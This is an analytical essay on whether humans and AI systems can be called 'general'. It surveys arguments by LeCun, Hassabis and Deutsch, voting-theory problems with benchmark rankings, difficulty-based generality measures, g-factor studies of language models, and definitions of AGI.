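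On this view, LeCun's examples are compatible with human generality. It is easy to construct a problem that defeats any mind. Someone picks a long random string, scrambles it with a secure one-way function and publishes only the result. A tiny program that stores the original string can output it at once, while a superintelligence might never find it. So no mind is perfectly general, but there can still be something special about a species that can learn so much more than chimpanzees can.

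Defenders of the concept have several names for that mistaken inference. They call it a *continuum fallacy* when someone treats a difference of degree as no difference, and a *nirvana fallacy* when someone dismisses something real because it is imperfect. They call it a *false dichotomy* when someone assumes a mind must be either universal or specialised, and a *straw superpower* when someone refutes a claim to unlimited ability that nobody made.

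Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that human intelligence "is not general in any meaningful way" is open to this criticism, because being far more general than any other animal is one meaningful way to be general. The criticism does not affect their narrower point that people are a poor standard for *complete* generality.

The weakness of the graded view is that it has no agreed scale. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a mind as more general if it can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments, but they say they can't quantify the environments. People and mice are easy to compare without a scale, because people can learn almost every kind of thing mice can and much more. Two minds are much harder to rank when each can learn things the other can't, which may be the case with people and today's AI systems.

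### Is there a threshold?

Other writers think that generality is all-or-nothing and that people have it. The best known is David Deutsch, a physicist and a founder of the theory of quantum computing. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a sympathetic account, quotes him as saying that "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers". According to its summary, he reasons that a computer program can emulate anything a physical object can do, limited only by memory and speed, which people can always increase, so reality can be computed, "and therefore explained".

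The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if the obstacle is speed or memory, people can use computers, as they have long used pencil and paper. If it is anything else, he argues, Rees is saying that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch likens to believing in magic.

*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) objects that Deutsch confuses what is possible in theory with actual performance, as if all Turing-complete computers were equally capable. Deutsch can reply that people could augment their brains' speed and memory. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel doubted that anyone can do this so easily.

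Even with unlimited memory, a person could carry out a computation without understanding it. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* gives himself in kindergarten as an example. He knew some arithmetic and could have learned the symbol manipulations of logic, so he could have carried out any computation one step at a time, but he would have had no idea why he was doing it. Deutsch could cite the fact that he later grew up to understand such things, but one child learning to understand some things doesn't show that people can learn to understand everything, and neither does Turing's theorem.

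The second part of Deutsch's answer to Rees assumes that whatever people can't explain has no explanation. But quantum theory explains things even though chimpanzees can't understand it. Deutsch would say that the comparison fails because people are universal explainers and chimpanzees aren't explainers at all. He can't use that as a premise, though, because whether people are universal explainers is the question at issue. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* argues that Rees has the more scientific view, since natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes.

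Patel asked whether every person can explain what the cleverest can. He cited a survey in which 21–24% of American adults were at the lowest level of literacy and could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence or totalling a bank deposit slip. Deutsch attributes differences between people to the knowledge they have acquired. That is plausible for deposit slips, which most people could learn to add up, but the idea that everyone could have invented quantum computing is much harder to believe. Deutsch's view also doesn't predict how long it would take them, so nobody can test it by watching people try.

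Deutsch also argues, in a passage from his essay "Creative Blocks" quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, that since people have this ability and apes do not, the information for how to achieve it must be in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. A commenter objects that some of it could come from the mother's control of the foetus's genes. Culture seems a more serious omission, because a person who grew up without language or teaching would explain very little. Also, a few genetic changes could either enlarge a brain gradually or carry it over a threshold.

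Some people who work on AI safety have made another argument for a threshold. They say that if every mind were just a bundle of specialised skills, we would expect animals such as octopuses to do things whose benefit to them we could never explain. But, they argue, we can always work out why an animal's behaviour succeeds, and scientists have yet to find anything that people can't model. They conclude that the human mind can model anything, up to the limits of its working memory.

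Critics reply that people could be cleverer than octopuses without having reached any upper limit on intelligence. The argument also overstates the evidence, since much animal behaviour is still unexplained, and a phenomenon that no human can model would look like an open problem.

One critic accepts that universality is all-or-nothing but thinks little follows from this, because a system might become universal through gradual improvement, without a sudden jump in what it can do. Current language models may already be universal. This matters for safety because those who expect a jump think developers may get only one chance to make a general AI safe. If abilities grow gradually, developers can find and fix problems in weaker systems.

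### Which human, and with what help?

Goldfeder and colleagues observe that people who call humans general may mean that an average educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as plan, move about, reason abstractly and understand what they see. Or they may mean that humans can specialise in anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics.

Someone who can learn any one trade can't necessarily learn them all. Suppose there are a thousand trades and each takes five years to master. A person could master nine in a working life of 45 years, with no time left to practise any of them, while humanity covers all thousand. Humanity's breadth can therefore be more than a hundred times one person's, even if everyone has the same kind of brain.

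The 747, Hassabis's example, is an achievement of civilisation. No single person could design and build one, and people 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours but built nothing of the kind. If we are calling civilisation general, it has become far more general without any comparable change in the brain, and much of that increase is due to writing, schools and trade.

Tools make as much difference. People can't fly or dive for miles with their bodies alone. Some blind people learn to find objects by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, but most people would need sonar. Anyone with a phone can play chess better than Carlsen by copying a program's moves. Yudkowsky and Soares count such achievements as evidence of human generality because people invented the tools. That is reasonable for the species, but it gives too much credit to a person who only copies the program's moves.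 Anyone who counts achievements that depend on tools should also let an AI system use tools, and give it extra credit for the ones it builds.

Allowing people every tool makes the comparison with AI meaningless, because the tools now include AI. A person who can consult a chatbot can do nearly anything the chatbot can do with text, so the chatbot could hardly ever outperform the person. A fair comparison has to list the permitted tools or limit them to those that existed by a certain date.

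For similar reasons, "human-level" means little until someone chooses the human. Definitions of AGI have chosen very different ones:

- Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, as Goldfeder and colleagues quote them, ask for the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult".
- Morris and colleagues use percentiles of skilled adults.
- Hassabis has asked for "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", which could mean any task that *somebody* can do.
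- Goldfeder and colleagues want a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, so it would have to outdo the best person at each one.

A system that can read an expiry date and total a deposit slip does better than about a fifth of American adults on the literacy tasks Patel mentioned, but nobody would call it human-level for that reason. Requiring a system to play chess like Carlsen and compose like Beethoven would demand more than any one person has ever achieved. Goldfeder and colleagues apply roughly that standard to people when they say that asking an educated adult to do these two things exposes the "hubris" of calling such an intelligence general. By that standard, no individual, including Beethoven, has ever been general or reached human level.

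The same problem affects proposed tests for AI. One suggestion is to train a system only on what people knew up to some date and see whether it can make later discoveries. If the discoveries came soon after that date, the system might succeed just by combining ideas already known. If the cutoff is 1940 and the discoveries date from 2020, success would be impressive, but almost every human being would fail.

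### The claims written out in full

Most claims in this debate leave out the tasks, the comparator or the budget. The table adds them where the arguments make them clear.

| Claim | Task domain | Comparator | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun: human generality is an illusion | Every computable task | None; success at all of them | One brain, with finite time and memory |
| LeCun: people are bad at chess | Chess | The best programs | One unaided player, in normal playing time |
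| Hassabis: brains are approximate Turing machines | Every computable task | None | Unlimited time, memory and data |
| Hassabis: brains are extremely general | Science, engineering, games | What hunter-gatherers needed | Civilisation, with its tools and history |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: people are much more general than other animals | Tasks that are new to the learner | Other animals, narrow AI | Many people, with tools they invented |
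| Deutsch: people are universal explainers | Everything that has an explanation | None | Any person, with unlimited time and added computing power |

LeCun's two claims are compatible with both of Hassabis's. A brain can fail at nearly every computable task in a lifetime and lose to a chess program, yet still be able to carry out any computation given unlimited time and belong to a species that built the 747. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept all of this too. LeCun even expects machines to surpass human intelligence "in all domains where humans are intelligent". A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* notes that this would meet most people's definition of AGI, and another calls a complaint like LeCun's purely terminological.

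That is true of much of the public exchange, but some disagreements remain when the claims are written out. Deutsch holds that, with enough time and computing power, people could come to understand anything that has an explanation. Rees thinks some of it may be permanently beyond us, and LeCun's view suggests the same. Deutsch and Rees can't both be right, but it is hard to see what would settle the question. Each new explanation fits Deutsch's view, but it also fits the view that there is a limit we haven't reached, and a problem no one has solved may yet be solved. Deutsch also disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, because if people are already universal explainers, another mind could be faster or have more memory but could not be more general.

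A more testable disagreement is about how much different skills have in common. Goldfeder and colleagues describe human intelligence as "a collection of specialized capabilities". Yudkowsky and Soares think people have mental machinery they can reuse in many subjects, and compare using it to learning a town from a map instead of memorising separate routes. Someone who has memorised the way to the shops may get there faster, but someone who has studied the map can also find a new address, avoid traffic or plan the streets of another town.

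Neither picture is right about every skill. A driver who can handle a blue car needs no extra practice to drive a red one. But a specialised program beat the best human players at Go, which some people had seriously predicted only a general AI could do. Most pairs of skills are somewhere in between, and researchers can measure how much learning one helps with the other. The results matter for AI safety because some proposals depend on building a system that is superhuman at engineering but knows little about human psychology. If the two skills rely on mostly the same mechanisms, such a system could quickly learn to manipulate people, and its developers would have to work to prevent that.

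## Can breadth be measured?

We can measure breadth once someone has chosen the tasks, their weights and a rule for combining the scores. No formula determines these choices, and people who make different but reasonable ones will often rank the same systems differently.

Suppose system A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 in three fields, while system B scores 0.6 in each. A has the higher mean, 0.63 to B's 0.60. B has the higher minimum, 0.6 to A's 0.1, and the higher geometric mean (the cube root of the product of the three scores), 0.60 to A's 0.43.

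Which rule is best, and so which system counts as "more general", depends on the use. If a job needs one success in each field, and the chances are independent, A will finish it 8% of the time and B 22%. But someone who can get the third kind of task done elsewhere is better off with A. If we instead count the fields in which each system reaches a standard, in the spirit of Morris and colleagues' definition, the ranking depends on the standard. At 0.5, B passes in three fields and A in two, but at 0.7, A still passes in two and B passes in none.

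Changing the weights can also reverse A's lead on the mean, as with the chess program and the chatbot. B leads as soon as the third field counts for more than 37.5% of the total instead of a third. If someone splits the third field into two and A scores 0.1 in both, A's mean over the four fields is only 0.5, though neither system has changed. Any score that weights a list of fields equally depends on how its makers drew up the list. This includes the ten-domain score for AGI that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids such lists, but its weights depend on the reference machine.

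A system with steadier scores across tasks is not always more general, as an example from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues shows. Two agents each answer 24 questions, divided into six tasks of four, and both have a mean score of 0.625. One gets at least one question right in every task, and its task scores have a variance of only 0.016. The other gets every question wrong in two tasks and has a variance of 0.203. But regrouping the same questions by subject shows that the steadier agent missed every question in one of the four subjects. Sorting them by difficulty shows that the uneven agent is reliable on easy questions and fails mostly on hard ones, while the steadier agent makes mistakes at every level.

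### Benchmarks as elections

Most benchmarks average a system's scores across tasks. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) says these benchmarks follow "unspoken utilitarian principles", since utilitarians also judge an outcome by adding up how well everyone does. The paper proposes using voting rules instead.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, develop the comparison with voting, with models as the candidates and tasks as the voters. They call a benchmark cardinal if it combines the scores themselves, usually by averaging, and ordinal if it uses only each task's ranking of the models. A common ordinal rule is the win rate, which is how often a model beats the others, counted across all tasks.

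Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, a famous result about voting, applies to the ordinal kind. With at least three models and three tasks, no ordinal rule can meet all of these conditions:

- No single task always decides the overall order.
- If one model beats another on every task, it also ranks higher overall.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each task.
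- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.

Win rates fail the condition about pairs of models. Zhang and Hardt give an example that compares three models, here called X, Y and Z, on nine tasks and then adds a fourth, W.

| Number of tasks | Order of the three models | Order after W joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

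At first X and Y tie with 10 wins each, and Z has 7. When a new model, W, is added, Y beats it on all nine tasks and X beats it on only six, so Y leads X by 19 wins to 16. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for X, an error that doesn't affect the order.) Yet X still beats Y on six of the nine tasks. If we read the ranking as a measure of breadth, adding W has made Y broader than X.

Averages avoid Arrow's theorem because they use the size of the scores, but they require a point on one task to be worth as much as a point on another. If someone replaces some of the answers in one test's answer key with random ones, the models' scores on that test move closer together but stay in the same order. The test then has less influence on the mean, so a different model may come first.

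Zhang and Hardt measured how far such irrelevant changes could move the rankings on seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks. The more the order of the models varied from task to task, the more the overall ranking could move. A benchmark that repeats one task a hundred times is perfectly stable, but it doesn't measure breadth. None of the benchmarks combined stability and variety better than a straight-line interpolation between that extreme and a set of random rankings. These figures describe the largest changes Zhang and Hardt could produce, so ordinary changes may have less effect. Still, a test of breadth needs varied tasks, which make a single overall ranking less stable.

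Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found a similar problem when they compared models on several qualities at once. On formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. A majority vote among the three qualities therefore forms a cycle with no winner. They found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. In 44 of the subjects, they found a case where adding one model reversed the order of two others.

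They also looked for conditions that rule out circles. One is that we can line up the models so that each quality peaks at one point and falls steadily on either side. This held in every subject for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and qualities they tried, so consistent rankings are often possible. But the condition holds when the models differ mainly along one line, and we need a measure of breadth partly to find out whether systems differ along one line or many.

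The choice of rule also affects how easily a narrow improvement can pass for a broad one. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train a model on to bring it to the top of the leaderboard. They assumed that training raises the scores on those tasks and leaves the rest unchanged. For the median model on MMLU, the developer would have to train on 16 of the 57 subjects if the leaderboard uses the mean, and between 44 and 45 if it uses the win rate. On a set of 24 harder tasks with 4,507 competing models, the figures are 13 for the mean and 22 for the win rate.

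Real training often improves related skills too, so these numbers are not forecasts, but they show that a model can rank first on average score after improving in fewer than a third of the subjects. Win rates guard against this better, but adding a new competitor can distort them, as W did.

### Success against difficulty

None of these rules accounts for how hard the tasks are. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues start from difficulty and measure a single system's evenness without comparing it to any other system.

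First, we need a number *h* for the difficulty of each task. It might come from the task itself, such as the number of items to remember, or from how many people fail it. Let ψ(*h*) be the agent's success rate on tasks of difficulty *h*, between 0 and 1. If we plot this rate against difficulty, the agent's *capability* is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

The next quantity, the curve's first moment, counts each success in proportion to its difficulty:

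*M* = ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h*

The *spread* is then

*S* = √(2*M* − Ψ<sup>2</sup>)

and *generality* is 1/*S*.

Spread measures how far an agent is from having all its successes on the easiest tasks. Suppose difficulties run from 0 to 10, and an agent solves everything up to 5 and nothing harder. Its capability is 5 and its first moment is 12.5, so 2*M* and Ψ<sup>2</sup> are both 25 and its spread is 0. No agent with the same capability has a smaller first moment, because this one's successes are all on the easiest tasks. An agent that solves half the tasks at every level also has a capability of 5, but its first moment is 25, so its spread is √(50 − 25), or 5. An agent that solves all the tasks harder than 5 and no others has the same capability and a spread of about 7.1.

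By this definition, an agent with a spread of 0 is infinitely general no matter how weak it is, so the assistant that does only simple tasks gets the same score as one that does everything.

Evenness makes agents easier to compare. *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018), an earlier report on the same idea, points out that if a fully general agent can solve one task, it can solve every easier one. If two agents are both fully general, the more capable one therefore solves everything the other does. The choice between means and win rates then matters little, because one agent is at least as good on every task and no choice of weights can reverse the order.

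Real agents are less regular than this. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 496 people 23 mazes, each a grid through which they had to find a route that collected as many yellow dots as possible. Difficulty depended on features such as maze size and dot density. To compare results across tests, the researchers rescaled generality to run from −1 to 1, with 0 for an agent whose success doesn't depend on difficulty. The average was 0.31. About 13% of the people scored below 0, which means that they tended to fail on the easier mazes, perhaps because their strategy suited some mazes and not others. Capability, meaning how far up the scale of difficulty a person got, was almost uncorrelated with generality (0.03).

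The letter-series study compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on puzzles that ask for a missing or following letter. It measured each puzzle's difficulty with a version of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts running time. People averaged 0.45 on the rescaled measure, and the more capable ones tended to be more even. Two programs built around regular steps through the alphabet scored very high on capability but were less even than most of the people, because they could solve hard series that used such steps but failed on simple series with a different kind of pattern. MagicHaskeller, a program that writes other programs from examples and wasn't designed for letter series, scored near the middle of the human range on both capability and evenness. The measure therefore identified specialists without anyone first sorting the puzzles into types.

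The measure can also test a claim about how a mind works. Researchers often speak of a rat's capacity for remembering smells, which implies that a rat would succeed up to some number of smells and then fail. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which ten rats had to tell a new odour from as many as 71 old ones. Most of the curves plotting success against the number of odours were nearly flat, so that number was a poor guide to whether a rat would succeed.

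A program's measured generality depends heavily on the scale of difficulty. They also rated 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species, using two reasonable scales. One counts how many of a flower's ten closest matches belong to another species, and the other counts how many yes-or-no questions it takes to classify the flower. A decision tree was the most general program on the first scale, and a support vector machine was the most general on the second. The most capable program also changed. Even stretching a scale without reordering any tasks, for example by taking logarithms, changes the area under the curve.

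The measure also still depends on how tasks are weighted. A perfect chess program that can't cook has a success rate of 0.9 at every level of difficulty if each level has nine chess puzzles and one cooking task, and 0.1 if those numbers are swapped. On a test made up only of chess puzzles, it would count as fully general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues have removed the need to choose the mix of easy and hard tasks, but someone still has to choose the mix of task types at each level.

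### A formula that penalises success

Dhar and colleagues define generality in two ways. Under the first definition, the average, system A from the start of this section is more general than system B if the three fields have equal weight.

Their second definition is the reciprocal of a spread, and a footnote says that it follows Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. But the formula is different. If *m* is the average difficulty of the tasks the model solves, their spread is the square root of

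∫ (*h* − *m*)<sup>2</sup> ψ(*h*) d*h*

This measures how far the model's successes lie from their average difficulty, not how far they are from being concentrated at the lowest difficulties. For a model that solves everything up to difficulty *c* and nothing harder, the integral is *c*<sup>3</sup>/12, so the spread grows as the model improves. The table applies both formulas to four imaginary agents.

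| What the agent solves | Capability | Spread, 2021 formula | Spread, 2025 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Everything up to difficulty 10 | 10 | 0 | 9.13 |
| Half the tasks at every level up to 10 | 5 | 5 | 6.45 |
| Everything from 8 to 10, nothing easier | 2 | 5.66 | 0.82 |

Since generality is the reciprocal, the 2025 formula rates the agent that solves everything up to 10 as about one-eleventh as general as the one that stops at 2. The 2021 formula rates both as fully general. The 2025 formula also rates the agent that solves everything lower than the one that solves half. It gives the same rating to an agent that handles only the easiest tasks and one that handles only the hardest, although Dhar and colleagues say that a small spread means success on the easier part of the range.

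Dividing the integral by capability would turn it into an ordinary variance, but would only reduce the factor of eleven to five. Using the 2021 formula fixes the problem. Their argument for wanting a second measure still holds despite the mistake, but their claim that such a measure is "stable under distributional shift" is too strong even for the correct formula, because the curve itself can move when the mix of tasks changes, as in the chess and cooking example.

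### What a common factor is

To look for *g*, the common factor that Spearman proposed in 1904, researchers take a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each test, and work out the correlation between every pair of columns. If all the correlations are positive, they call the result a positive manifold. They then find the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the differences among test-takers. This is the first principal component, and its share of the variance shows how strong the common factor is. (Factor analysis, a related method, also allows for measurement error.)

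If each pair of *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, and *r* isn't negative, that share is

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*

If each pair of five tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 60% of the variance in scores. It would explain 20% even if the tests were uncorrelated, so the percentage means little without the number of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the usual share for people at 40–60%.

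A strong factor doesn't prove there is a single ability. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, which is the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, which would be something in the mind that causes it. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the pattern also arises if each test draws on a different sample of many small abilities and the samples overlap. In a later theory, separate abilities help one another grow during childhood. Both theories explain the correlations without a single cause.

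### Looking for the factor in language models

In an early attempt, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, but three factors described the results better than one. The researchers named these factors comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. Together, the three accounted for 82% of the variance. Training models to follow instructions was associated with better reasoning and worse language modelling, which is hard to explain with a single ability. However, 29 models are few for this kind of analysis, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistical model fitted the data rather poorly.

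In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) asked whether such correlations indicate artificial general intelligence or only achievement. According to Krakauer's summary, they used 591 models and 12 benchmarks, and one factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They preferred "achievement" because the models' results resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

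More recent studies mostly find a strong factor too, but they disagree about what it is. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses 156 models on 10 popular benchmarks and finds that one factor explains 75% of the variance. It calls this strong evidence for a "general capability" factor, but also treats it as a defect of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. The result is consistent with both readings. Ten tests that all require a model to read a question and reason in text might correlate strongly even if the models differed widely at other kinds of work.

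*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Kearns (2026), argues that the dominant factor mostly reflects model size, meaning the number of adjustable values in a model. Public leaderboards include models of very different sizes, and larger ones tend to do better at nearly everything. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, and those abilities produce the scores with some error. The dominant factor disappeared when the data were analyzed this way. The statistical model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, and it predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than methods based on size and scores alone. If Kearns is right, the strength of the factor depends partly on the sizes of the models that companies happened to release.

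Krakauer used 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 to test whether the factor has changed over time. For the 19 models with scores on all five of the main benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Part of that share reflects progress, since later models beat earlier ones at everything. After Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each benchmark, the share was still 77%.

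The evidence for the "fall" in the title is less secure. On four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards. Krakauer links the change to the arrival of models trained for long reasoning, but says that four models are too few to confirm it. Random scores for four models on four tests would often produce a first component about as large as 64%. Another possible explanation is that the best models were getting close to full marks on the older benchmarks, so the remaining differences between them were small and partly noise. When Krakauer added the models one at a time to a single pool, the share stayed above 90%.

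Krakauer then subtracted the common factor. The ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative, which Krakauer takes as a sign of specialisation hidden beneath the factor. But the subtraction almost guarantees that average. All five benchmarks had nearly the same weight in the factor, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. If five quantities always add up to zero and vary by the same amount, their average correlation is exactly −0.25. The pattern among the pairs is better evidence. Hard mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated, as were simple arithmetic problems and writing code, so there may well be two smaller groups of skills beneath the factor.

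### Why a strong factor doesn't make a system broad

Correlations depend on differences between systems, not on how well they all perform. If every model's score on a bookkeeping test fell by 40 points, every correlation would stay the same, and so would the common factor. But the models would be much worse at bookkeeping, which would matter to a buyer who cared about breadth.

A task that every system fails can't affect the factor, because its scores don't vary. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that test designers usually leave out such tasks, along with those that everyone passes. This makes sense when the purpose is to tell people apart, but it is a serious omission when judging breadth, because a weakness that all current systems share would never appear.

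A system's own score on the factor can also hide a gap. Hernández-Orallo's 2018 report compares an agent that scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on each of five tasks with one that scores 1 on four of them and 0 on the fifth. Both average 0.8. Their *g* scores can also be similar, because a *g* score is a weighted sum, and wouldn't show that the second agent always fails the same task.

In the maze study, by contrast, no single factor accounted for more than 12.3% of the variance, yet some people performed very evenly across tasks. And because a factor is a property of the group tested, adding many copies of one unusual specialist would change it without changing any of the other systems. This is unlikely to happen with human test-takers, but AI leaderboards contain many slightly altered copies of the same few models.

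Krakauer suggests that "models are approaching AGI" should be a claim about correlations, meaning that one component increasingly accounts for performance across tasks. This takes the psychologists' definition of general intelligence seriously, which AI researchers have seldom done. Oddly, though, that component would disappear if every model learned to do every task perfectly, as it does for fifty identical chatbots.

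A strong factor is more useful for prediction. If it holds for a certain kind of model, we can use a few tests to estimate how a new model of that kind will do on the others, which saves time and money. It also makes rankings more stable, because averages and win rates give similar results when the tasks put the models in nearly the same order. However, benchmarks with such tasks are the uniform ones in Zhang and Hardt's comparison, and a ranking is least informative about breadth when all its tests measure much the same thing.

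### Can one scale hold every system?

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no single scale of general intelligence will work. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and a more general intelligence as one that can achieve a broader range of goals in a broader range of environments. But they see no principled way to sort the many possible goals and environments into types and weight them. One model might score a system's intelligence at 3.56, while another, about equally plausible, would give a very different score.

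Chilson and Schwitzgebel think using people as the standard doesn't help, because it favours whatever our species is good at. People learn languages easily but are poor at abstract logic and can't hold much in mind at once. We wouldn't accept a dolphin's judgement that we are unintelligent because we can't echolocate. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, sometimes within the same subject.

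System A and system B are a small example of their argument, and the flower-sorting programs are a real one. But some comparisons are not arbitrary. If system C scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 in the three fields, it beats B in all of them and is never worse than A. Every rule that rewards better scores will put C above B, whatever the weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that a chess machine is narrower than a person by "almost any plausible metric".

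Such clear cases become rare as the list of tasks grows. If a coin toss decided which of two systems did better on each of ten tasks, one of them would win all ten only about once in 500 comparisons. Winning every task is more common when scores on different tasks are correlated. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that these correlations are weak. They are strong among language models on standard benchmarks, so one number summarises those results fairly well. That doesn't show that one number could also cover driving, nursing and grasping objects, which those benchmarks leave out, or a comparison between a language model and an octopus.

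A purpose can also supply the weights. A hospital choosing an assistant can list the tasks it needs, decide how much each one matters, and rule out any system that is unsafe at even one of them. The resulting ranking would not be arbitrary for the hospital, though it would be of little use to a law firm. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept such a ranking, since they describe generality as relative to the goals and environments of interest. They reject rankings that are presented as independent of anyone's purposes.

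Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a machine's odd mistakes don't prove that it lacks general intelligence, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't prove that people lack it. They are replying to critics who say that an image-recognition program understands nothing because researchers can make it misidentify a picture by altering it in ways that people can't see. A high score on an IQ test isn't evidence of wide ability in a machine either, even if it is in a person, because the correlations that justify the inference come from people.

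A single bizarre error proves little, but if a system fails one in five of the easy tasks in some field, its users can't rely on it there, however strange or familiar its way of thinking is. To measure the failure rate, someone has to draw many easy tasks from the field, including ones so easy that nobody would normally think to test them, and count the failures.

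## Is a general system one that can do many things or one that can learn them?

People use "general" in both senses, and a system can be general in one sense but not the other. Some definitions of AGI are about the tasks a system can already do, and others are about how efficiently it learns new ones. Where the line between the two falls depends on how much practice a test allows and on what counts as part of the system.

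### Definitions based on what a system can do

The levels that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023 are the best-known definition of this type. An "Emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" correspond to the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

Each level has a narrow and a general version. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that AlphaGo, the first program to master Go, is narrow but belongs at the 99th percentile. ChatGPT in 2023 was general but only at the Emerging level. A general system has to reach a level's standard on most cognitive tasks, but not all. Narrow systems handle "clearly scoped" tasks and general ones handle a "wide range", with no category in between. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead use several levels of generality.

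Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, replaced the open-ended range of tasks with ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. They took these from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of mental test results. A score of 100% means the system matches a well-educated adult.

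GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero on long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues' website lists scores for only these two models. In *Do we already have AGI?* (April 2026), Benjamin Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 would do better, especially on memory, if it had software that let it work as an agent, but he strongly doubted that it would reach 100%.

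Both definitions include some learning, which Morris and colleagues treat as a prerequisite for generality. In the ten-ability score, long-term memory storage is worth 10 points. Another point goes to "adaptation", which testers can check with a card-sorting game in which the player must infer the rule from being told "right" or "wrong". A system that failed both could still score 89%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% with no long-term storage would have a form of amnesia. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that breadth in this definition means covering the ten domains, and doesn't require a system to cope with new conditions.

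### Definitions based on learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. The measure must account for the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and how hard it is to generalise from these to the tasks. He called skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence".

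Chollet's reason is that developers can make a system very good at any number of tasks by giving it unlimited built-in knowledge or practice, and the system can still be unable to handle a new one. Suppose two people play a piano piece equally well, one after ten lessons and the other after a thousand. They would get the same mark on a test of how well they play, but on Chollet's definition the one who needed ten lessons is more intelligent, provided they started with similar knowledge.

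*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. The doubt seems stronger for generality. A seventy-year-old engineer who speaks six languages may learn less efficiently than she did at twenty, but she can do far more, and many people would call her more general for that reason.

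Yudkowsky and Soares also advise judging generality by how much a system learns rather than how much it knows. In their comparison of two newcomers to a town, Alice memorises separate routes while Beth studies the map.

The example doesn't separate knowing from learning as clearly as the advice does, because Beth also knows more about the town. A test with a hundred random addresses would reveal her advantage without anyone watching her learn. To compare how well the two learn, we would have to move them to another town and observe how they learn to get around.

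### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the test that uses unfamiliar games without instructions, comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The foundation defines AGI as a system that can learn everything people can, at least as efficiently as they do. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, depending on the game. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols so that players can rely only on basic ideas such as gravity, symmetry and the persistence of objects.

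Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. To keep the games varied, the designers considered two games too alike if one program could solve both and be half as long as two separate solutions put together.

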